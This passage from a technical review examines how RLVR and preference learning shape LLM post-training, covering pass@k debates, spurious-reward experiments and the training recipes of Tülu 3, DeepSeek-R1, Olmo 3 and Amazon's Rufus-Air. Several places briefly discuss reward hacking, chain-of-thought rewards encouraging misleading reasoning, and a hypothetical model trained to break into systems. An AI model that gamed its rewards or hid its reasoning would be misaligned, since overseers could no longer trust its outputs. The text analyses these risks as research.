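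Hybrid post-training, a method that Wang and colleagues describe, uses this fact to choose a training method for each problem. The model first makes several attempts. If enough succeed, it trains by reinforcement learning, and otherwise it imitates a demonstration. One success was enough for Qwen models, while Llama models needed more than two in eight attempts. Both families used the same verifier and formula, but the best threshold depended on what the models could already do.

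### What the formula leaves out

Shao and colleagues, who first set out this unified form, gave the reward function its own column in their comparison of methods, next to the data source and the gradient coefficient. Wang and colleagues organize their RLVR chapters by prompts, answers and gradient coefficient, and treat the reward as one part of the gradient coefficient. This makes algorithms easier to compare, but it obscures the reward, which is the most important choice for a reader who wants to know what a model is being trained to do.

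The algorithm also has effects that the reward does not specify. The factor 1/|y| divides an answer's advantage by its length in tokens, so long wrong answers receive a weaker penalty per token than short ones. With an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. Lambert warns that this kind of averaging can lead a model to think for longer than it needs to. A user who notices the longer answers might assume that the reward favored them. OLMo 3 and Magistral changed the calculation to remove the bias.

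Some evidence suggests that the reward can matter little. Wu cites experiments in which random or incorrect rewards worked about as well as correct ones for certain models, including Qwen2.5-Math. Random rewards should not have helped if the reward alone decided the outcome.

Knowing the reward also isn't enough to decide whether training counts as alignment. By the standard that Chen's team applied to buggy code, the training in *Euston* corrects misalignment only if the model could already tell that a statement was false. If it couldn't, the model is learning mathematics from the same reward.

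Finally, the weights apply only to the answers used in training, while each update changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else. The formula gives the size of the push on a correct proof, but it doesn't predict how that push will affect the model's response to a request for medical advice or a one-paragraph summary. Qwen models trained on mathematics problems became worse at following instructions, even though no reward encouraged them to ignore instructions.

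## Do verifiable rewards add ability or bring out what is already there?

Some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random. One explanation, called elicitation, is that the models could already solve the problems and training made them do so more reliably.

If that is all RLVR does, the label "capability technique" needs qualifying, because RLVR makes the model more dependable without enabling it to do anything new. It would then select among abilities the model acquired in pretraining, as researchers said preference training does.

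Zhang and colleagues call the dispute "Sharpening or Discovery". On the sharpening view, reinforcement learning gives more weight to correct answers the base model already produces. On the discovery view, it finds solutions the base model would not produce even with repeated sampling. Liu and colleagues report the same controversy, and both surveys rely largely on one kind of test.

### Counting solved problems with pass@k

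The test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. They then average over all the problems in a benchmark.

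Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 30% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, the model solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but the base model had overtaken the trained one by the tenth attempt. Most users would still prefer the trained model, because one correct answer among 99 wrong ones is of little use to someone who can't check them.

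The test also has no natural cut-off for the number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a problem it "can't solve" is one it solves too rarely to notice. A problem that the model solves on 0.27% of attempts has about an even chance of staying unsolved after 256 attempts. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 5%, that would look like a new ability at 256 attempts and like an existing one brought out at 100,000.

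### When base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

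They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its scores, in percent, on other problems from the same collection and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Same collection, pass@1 | Same collection, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
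| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain on single attempts came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely moved. Pass@256 fell mainly after that, when single attempts were improving little. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, and three of them left pass@256 on the same collection slightly above the base model's. These differences are too small to show that the models learned to solve new problems, but they don't show a loss either.

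The lists of solved problems support the sharpening view more directly. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Training on a stronger model's answers had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given, presumably because R1's answers contained steps that the smaller model would almost never have written.

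Part of the narrowing comes from lost variety, since training tends to make a model's answers more alike. Liu and colleagues cite an equation for this trade:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is performance, H is entropy (how varied the model's choices are), and a and b are constants fitted to a training run. As H falls to zero, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a, so the model stops improving once its choices no longer vary. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

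### Longer training

The main evidence that verifiable rewards add ability comes from a 2025 project, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the models could explore.

According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the drift penalty is measured from a fixed starting point, so it grows as the model improves and eventually outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically resets the starting point to a recent copy of the model. For a token that has become four times as probable, the penalty's contribution to the weight is −0.75β just before a reset and 0 just after.

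Accounts of ProRL's results differ in emphasis. Liu and colleagues write that it found solution paths the base model lacked entirely, and Zhang and colleagues write that it improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that ProRL's developers also acknowledged a loss on pass@k. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that the gains were largest where the base model had struggled.

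ProRL therefore seems to conflict with Yue's experiment, in which more training lowered pass@256. The drift penalty alone can't explain the difference. Yue and colleagues trained without one, and when they added a small penalty, pass@128 was much lower. The resets or the wider range of tasks may matter more, but the two projects differ in too many ways to tell.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

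A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer will sometimes be right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On the AIME, they found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that was ambiguous.

One base-model answer printed as correct shows how hard such checking is. The problem concerns 900 residents who own up to four kinds of object, and the answer is 73. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805. Both results are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the right answer.

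Wen and colleagues argue that pass@k overstates base models' ability because it counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and had a smaller reasoning model check each solution several times. The base model caught up on pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

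The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. The checker was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it may favor the long, explicit style that reasoning models use. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its judgments by hand, but the result still comes from one pair of models and 60 AIME problems. In the 2026 conference version, they extend the claim to programming, where lucky guesses are much rarer because a program has to pass every test.

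They also offer a mathematical reason why rewarding only answers could improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 30%. The average reward is then 0.42 and its standard deviation about 0.49. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (0.90 − 0.42) / 0.49 ≈ +0.97

flawed reasoning: (0.30 − 0.42) / 0.49 ≈ −0.24

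Training therefore favors sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning produces correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. But it also rewards lucky answers. In the researchers' run, many correct answers to easy problems still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 training steps.

The argument doesn't settle the dispute, because it depends on the model already writing some sound solutions. Making those more common is a form of sharpening, although pass@k alone understates its value.

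### Rewards that contain no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, approached the question from the other direction by removing the information from the reward. (They are not the Shao and colleagues who introduced GRPO.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured its gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
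| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An answer matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the 21.4-point gain from them must reflect something the model could already do or something about the test. Correct rewards added another 7.7 points, but the experiment can't show whether those came from new ability or from existing ability that random rewards didn't bring out.

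The effect of random rewards depends heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, notes that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

Random rewards should push each answer up as often as down, so it isn't clear why they change a model at all. *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to the limit that GRPO puts on each update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper bound, because rising to 100% is only an 11% increase, but it can fall to the lower bound of 72%. The limit therefore stops some downward pushes on high-probability tokens but no upward ones, so the model does more of what it already did often.

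One such habit in this model was reasoning by writing Python code without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

*Checking the Checkers* lists two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. The other is that any strong enough model gains from random rewards, whatever its family, and that the bias from the limit is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly holds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are.

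*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and trained models on them with rewards assigned by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. The same pattern appeared in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, so the instruction alone can bring out useful behavior in more than one model family.

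These experiments are strong evidence that some RLVR gains come from bringing out abilities the model already had, but they don't show that all of them do. A result from one unusually responsive model is also weak evidence of how much correct rewards add elsewhere.

### Contaminated tests and unequal budgets

Some reported gains may be neither sharpening nor discovery, because the model may have seen the benchmark problems in training. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer on 58% of MATH-500 problems but on none from the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. A Llama model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 and 0% on the AIME.

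The simplest explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500 or close copies of it. If so, a higher MATH-500 score after RLVR could mean that the model reproduces memorized answers more often. This weakens the spurious-reward results, most of which rely on that benchmark. It also complicates Yue's comparison, since a base model that has memorized some solutions will produce them given enough attempts.

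Another problem is that some researchers let a trained model make many attempts but allow the base model only one or a few. Tu and colleagues argue that both should get the same number of attempts, k, and that results should cover a range of k. They also retested published models under one set of conditions, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with a reported 46.7%. ProRL's model scored 45.6%; its developers had reported 48.1%.

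The published score was too high in eight of fourteen cases and too low in six. ProRL's model scored 6.4 points higher on one benchmark than its developers had reported. The comparison includes only trained models, so it shows that scores are unreliable but not how much each model gained from training. An AIME has only 30 problems, so chance and sampling settings can move a score by three to five points.

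Base models can also look weaker than they are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of base Qwen models, so part of the gain after training with verifiable rewards may only reverse that loss. In a blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outperform the base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

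Tu and colleagues still conclude that RLVR is effective where programs can check the results. They want researchers to match the number of attempts and check for contamination before treating gains in reasoning as established. They also want researchers to measure side effects, such as models answering when they should admit uncertainty.

### Evidence from 2026

The most informative of the newer studies tracks individual problems instead of averages. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. The average fell, which hid the gains.

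Their explanation starts from the usual practice of sampling eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of all 256 attempts failing is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. The problem already counts as solved under pass@256, so further training on it can't raise that score but can make the model's answers less varied.

Most training goes to such problems. Averaged over two harder benchmarks, the last 15 training passes raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal on problems where all eight answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues trained only on these problems, using a reward of −1 for each wrong answer to make the model less likely to repeat its failed attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

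A practical method built on this idea beat the base model at 256 attempts by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 on Minerva, and equaled it on a third benchmark. On the 2025 AIME it led by ten points, or three problems out of 30. Some apparent discoveries could also be luck, since a model that solves a problem on 0.3% of attempts will fail all 256 almost half the time. The results show that RLVR need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but they are weak evidence of large new abilities.

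The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning sharpened models that had already trained on worked solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Training on the solutions first may leave little for reinforcement learning to improve, so experiments that begin after supervised fine-tuning could understate what it adds.

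Other work from 2026 supports sharpening. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities. Its evidence is one run on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, that would be a drop from 20 solved to 19.

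In ordinary training runs, base models still overtake trained ones when both get many attempts, but this depends on the starting model, the choice of problems and the length of training. The experiments are also small by the standards of leading developers. Wen and colleagues note that cost has kept most studies of RLVR to models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold above 7 billion parameters. A limit found at this scale may not apply to much larger models trained with far more reinforcement learning.

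### How well the surveys report the evidence

Both surveys from September 2025 present the two sides fairly where they discuss the dispute, but are less balanced elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues call the question open, then write in a later section on base models that reinforcement learning serves "chiefly to resharpen latent competencies", which adopts the view that it brings out existing ability.

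Liu and colleagues take three positions on this question. In the introduction, they write that reinforcement learning can unlock abilities in language models "beyond their pre-trained knowledge". In the section on experimental findings, they describe the matter as controversial. In a section on training without outside supervision, they treat it as settled that RLVR only activates what pretraining taught, and say that it "does not bring new external information to LLMs". Even if RLVR only sharpens existing abilities, that last claim isn't quite right, because the verifier provides information about which of the model's answers are correct.

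Zhang and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by pointing out that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning share much of their mathematics, but this doesn't show whether a trained model solves new problems. Their suggestion to study when each effect dominates is more useful and fits the results of 2026. They also cite experiments in which models learned new skills by combining old ones. This counts as discovery if a new combination of familiar steps is a new ability, and mathematicians would usually say it is.

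A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the success of reinforcement learning as "highly contingent". It suggests that training sharpens a model where it already succeeds, and may produce new behavior near the limit of what it can do. It also cites a proof that reinforcement learning algorithms of this kind make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. In practice, a model can still improve on such a problem by training on easier ones, because all its answers depend on the same parameters.

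### Elicitation and alignment

RLVR can make a model more capable even if it mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. A model that solves a problem in 90% of attempts is more capable, in the sense that matters to most users, than one that solves it in 2%. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that RLVR routinely creates abilities the base model lacked.

Evidence of elicitation isn't enough to establish the alignment view. OpenAI's researchers called Codex misaligned partly because it could have written better code, but they also required that a model know what the user wanted, and pass@k can't show that. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts may be inconsistent, and its failures don't show that it recognized the request and did something else.

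Developers can also elicit harmful abilities. Suppose a base model occasionally writes a program that breaks into a computer system. A verifier could detect each successful break-in, and RLVR could train the model to succeed nearly every time. The training would add no new ability, but few people would call the resulting model better aligned.

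## Do training recipes keep preference learning and verifiable rewards apart?

Developers often train one model with both preference learning and RLVR, even though a survey can put the two in separate chapters. Some developers have published test scores after each stage of training, so readers can check whether the surveys' division holds. If it does, preference learning should mainly make people like a model's answers more, and RLVR should mainly improve reasoning.

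### Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. Each stage had its own algorithm and its own source of judgment, so the recipe fits the surveys' categories well.

Fine-tuning used about 940,000 prompts covering chat, mathematics, programming and safety. For the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model and several others answered the same prompts, and a synthetic pipeline rather than human labelers judged which answers were better. The RLVR stage then used verifiers for mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints. The table gives scores, in percent, after each stage.

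| Test | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (helpfulness, judged by a model) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
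| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | – |

Nearly all the improvement on AlpacaEval came from DPO, as one would expect from the surveys. The mathematics scores do not fit that expectation. The 8B model gained 12.2 points on MATH after fine-tuning, and 10.5 of them came from DPO. The 405B model was the only one in which DPO lowered the MATH score and RLVR raised it.

One likely reason is that the preference data covered more than style. Training a model to prefer the better of two solutions can also improve its mathematics, and about 35,000 of the roughly 425,000 prompts that the team gathered for DPO were mathematics problems. Others concerned programming.

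In both models with TruthfulQA scores, the whole gain came from DPO, and the score fell slightly during RLVR. These results don't support Srivastava and Aggarwal's suggestion that verifiable rewards may have made Tülu 3 more truthful.

Lambert's team also tried mixing the two methods. In one experiment, they used verifiers to filter a set of more than 66,000 preference pairs, keeping the 26,000 or so whose preferred answer met its constraints. Training on the filtered pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average across all tests, so the final 8B recipe used the unfiltered pairs. In another experiment, they added a reward model's score to the verifier's reward during RLVR. The combined reward was noisier and worked worse than the verifier's reward alone.

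DPO also affected what RLVR could achieve. A model that skipped DPO reached the same training reward on GSM8K, but it had to drift further from its starting point. Starting RLVR from the stronger model usually gave better results on new problems. The effects of the two stages are therefore not entirely separate, because RLVR builds on what DPO has already changed.

### DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero, trained only with rule-based rewards, reasoned well but was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. *DeepSeek-R1*, also published in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes how DeepSeek's researchers dealt with these problems by going back to the base model and alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

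DeepSeek began with a "cold start", fine-tuning the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. After a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, it collected the model's good answers for a second round of fine-tuning. That set had about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, as Lambert notes. A last round of reinforcement learning combined several rewards. DeepSeek called the three intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

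| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rule-based reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

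The step from Dev1 to Dev2 supports the surveys' division between preference learning and verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points but hardly changed instruction following. Scores rose by about 6 points on AlpacaEval and fell by about 4 on ArenaHard, the two tests in which another model judges the answers.

Even this stage included a reward meant to satisfy a human preference, although a program calculated it. To stop the model from mixing languages, the researchers rewarded the proportion of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target was English and 90 of 100 words were in English, the reward was 0.9. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but the researchers kept it because people found the results more readable.

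Accounts differ on whether the second round of fine-tuning continued from Dev2, as Wang and colleagues report, or restarted from the base model, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports. If it restarted, the earlier reinforcement learning affected R1 only through the answers that Dev2 contributed to the training set.

The last stage used the same algorithm, GRPO, for every reward. Rules scored mathematics, programming and logic, while learned reward models scored general requests. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't favor long ones. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning.

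The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning as well as the answer. Its reward was learned, but this was not preference learning in the strict sense because the labels did not rank one response against another.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Even so, the stage raised AlpacaEval by about 25 points and ArenaHard by about 17. The ArenaHard result warrants some caution because the reward resembled the test: DeepSeek-V3 had chosen the preferred answers using a prompt in ArenaHard's format.

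In the last stage, R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1746 to 2029, a larger increase than in the stage devoted to reasoning. The researchers nevertheless described the last stage's gains in mathematics and code as marginal. It is unclear from the scores which reward was responsible, because the preference rewards began only after 1,300 steps.

### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, which also developed Tülu 3, kept the same three stages for its reasoning model but used DPO for a different purpose, to improve the model's abilities. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that developers had mostly used preference training to fit models to human values and tastes, so most recent open projects on reasoning models had left it out.

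By then, fine-tuning Olmo 3 further to imitate the reasoning of Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, made it worse. The same Qwen answers became useful again when the researchers paired each one with a much poorer answer and used DPO to train Olmo 3 to prefer the better of the two. They call this delta learning because the difference in quality between the answers matters more than how good the better one is. That difference must be reliable, but it doesn't have to be a matter of taste.

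These are the 32-billion-parameter model's scores, in percent:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After 750 steps of RLVR | After 2,300 steps of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

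On programming and instruction following, the stages did almost the opposite of what the surveys' labels suggest. DPO raised the LiveCodeBench score by 6.1 points, while RLVR added less than 2. DPO lowered both instruction-following scores, and RLVR raised them well above where they had started. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. These changes exceed the usual variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.9 on IFEval.

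The AlpacaEval scores fit the conventional view better. DPO added 9.5 points, and the longer RLVR run erased that gain. This agrees with the earlier finding that Olmo models satisfied more constraints after RLVR but gave lower-quality responses. However, the smaller model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly during RLVR.

As with Tülu 3, the order of the stages mattered. Reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3 more when it followed DPO than when it followed fine-tuning directly.

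### Rewards from written criteria

Tülu 3 and R1 rely mainly on two kinds of judge: a program, and a model or pipeline that compares answers. Developers can also use a rubric. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they break response quality into explicit criteria, have a language model assess each, and combine the results into a single reward.

A rubric for grading explanations of opportunity cost might give 3 points for identifying the best alternative given up, 2 for a concrete example and 1 for avoiding jargon. If the judge decides that an answer meets only the first and last criteria, the answer earns 4 of 6 points, a reward of about 0.67.

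A rubric lists in advance the criteria that a reward model would have to infer from labelers' choices. Developers can read and correct these criteria, but the rubric may leave out something labelers would have noticed, and the reward still depends heavily on how well the judge applies each criterion.

Developers also use rubrics where a program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that combined verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers with rubric rewards for open-ended questions, which worked better than either kind alone. Another project, LongTraceRL, used a rubric to score intermediate reasoning steps, so training could favor well-reasoned correct answers over lucky guesses. Research on such methods has grown enough to fill more than one survey, including *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language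 Models* (2026).

OpenAI applied a similar idea to safety in deliberative alignment, a method Guan and colleagues described in December 2024. To create fine-tuning data, they first gave a model users' requests together with the relevant safety policy, and the model reasoned about how the policy applied before answering. A judge model that also had the policy selected the good examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the selected examples, so that it learned to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them.

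In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a judge model with access to the policy scored the answers, and its scores became the reward. The judge did not see the chain of thought during this stage, because rewarding it directly could have encouraged misleading reasoning.

Deliberative alignment aims for safe behavior, but it uses the long reasoning that surveys usually discuss under capability. Its reward also falls between preference learning and verifiable rewards, because the rules come from a written policy, as they might for a verifier, but applying them takes judgment. For example, a simple program can't assess the context that determines whether a response gives dangerous help.

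### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's next approach combined reasoning, agent tasks and "human alignment" in a single stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that training on them one after another can make a model forget what it learned earlier, and that training on them together avoids much of this forgetting.

The developers first trained separate specialist models for writing, general questions and six other areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists produced training data for one general model. After fine-tuning on that data, the general model performed only slightly below the specialists, and the merged reinforcement learning stage effectively closed the gap.

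In that stage, rules scored the results of reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a model judged each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. Both kinds of task used a version of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation.

Developers can still train on one part alone after merging the stages. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data, with a smaller penalty for long answers. It differed from V3.2 largely in the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning.

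For its next generation, DeepSeek removed the merged stage. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still trains specialists with fine-tuning and GRPO, but then combines more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward those of the relevant specialist. The quantity to minimize is

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

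Here π is the final model, πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. KL is the same measure as in the drift penalty, but here it pulls the model toward the specialists instead of holding it near its starting point. The formula contains no reward, so a survey of V4's last stage alone would include neither preference learning nor RLVR, although the final model learns from specialists that developers trained with rewards.

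DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that learn from many human comparisons and output a single number. The model being trained now judges answers itself, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. The developers say that this needs only a small set of human annotations and makes the scores highly robust. But a model that judges its own answers could develop blind spots that affect both tasks, so the robustness claim needs outside testing.

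### Amazon's eight stages

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a recipe with the opposite structure. The Amazon team started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a public model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight separate stages: fine-tuning, reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of agent task, and finally RLHF.

The order depended mostly on how easily a model could exploit each reward. Mathematics and programming came early because their verifiers are hard to exploit. RLHF came last to minimize the time the model spent training on a reward it might learn to game. Instruction following came fairly early, even though a judge model scored it against a rubric. The team reasoned that the model being trained could already do most of what the rubric required, so it had little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious reward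 hacking at that stage.

Several changes fit the surveys' categories. Reinforcement learning on programming raised the LiveCodeBench score by 7.3 points, and instruction-following training with the rubric raised the IFBench score by 14.0. RLHF raised the model's win rate against a reference model, as scored by a judge, by 6.0 points on hard prompts and 14.4 on creative writing. Meanwhile, scores on the other tests the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

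Reinforcement learning on reasoning fits less well. It raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions by 5.3 points but lowered its 2025 AIME score by 2.8 points. Most of the model's ability in competition mathematics was already present after fine-tuning, when it scored 90.8% on the same exam.

Chang and colleagues also had to choose prompts carefully to limit the side effects of RLHF. When they trained on an unfiltered set of public prompts, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse. With another set, the reward model could not reliably score complex requests, and scientific reasoning declined. They eventually used 75,815 filtered prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness.

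The team calls this stage RLHF, but they collected no new human judgments. They scored the answers with an existing public reward model and used GRPO to update the model based on those scores. The prompts came from a dataset with human preference labels, but the team didn't train on the labels.

Two technical reports from November 2026 describe still other orders of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning for three of its models. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a long period of learning from a stronger model, a short run of DPO, and then three runs of reinforcement learning with brief fine-tuning stages between them. Its developers use fine-tuning to introduce particular abilities and reinforcement learning to improve them.

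### Stage, algorithm or reward

Dividing training by stage describes Tülu 3 well but is of little use for DeepSeek-V3.2, which combines several kinds of training in one stage. Dividing it by algorithm works no better, because Chang and colleagues used GRPO for RLHF and the Olmo team used DPO to improve reasoning.

The source of the reward is the most useful of the three because it affects how developers train models. *What Broke & Why* distinguishes between rewards that a program calculates and the more easily exploited rewards from a model trained on human preferences or labels. DeepSeek's 400-step limit and Amazon's order of stages reflect that difference.

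It is more accurate to distinguish three sources of reward than two: a program, a model trained on preferences or labels, and a model applying written criteria. Much of the preference data in these recipes no longer comes directly from people. DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answers for R1's helpfulness reward, and a synthetic pipeline did so for Tülu 3. Rubric judges are also models, but they apply written criteria instead of predicting which answer people would choose.

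Even this version doesn't show what the training is for. R1's language reward was computed by a program but used to suit readers' preferences, and Olmo 3's preference pairs were used to improve mathematics and programming. To separate capability from alignment, a survey would have to record the purpose and measured effects of training as well as the reward.

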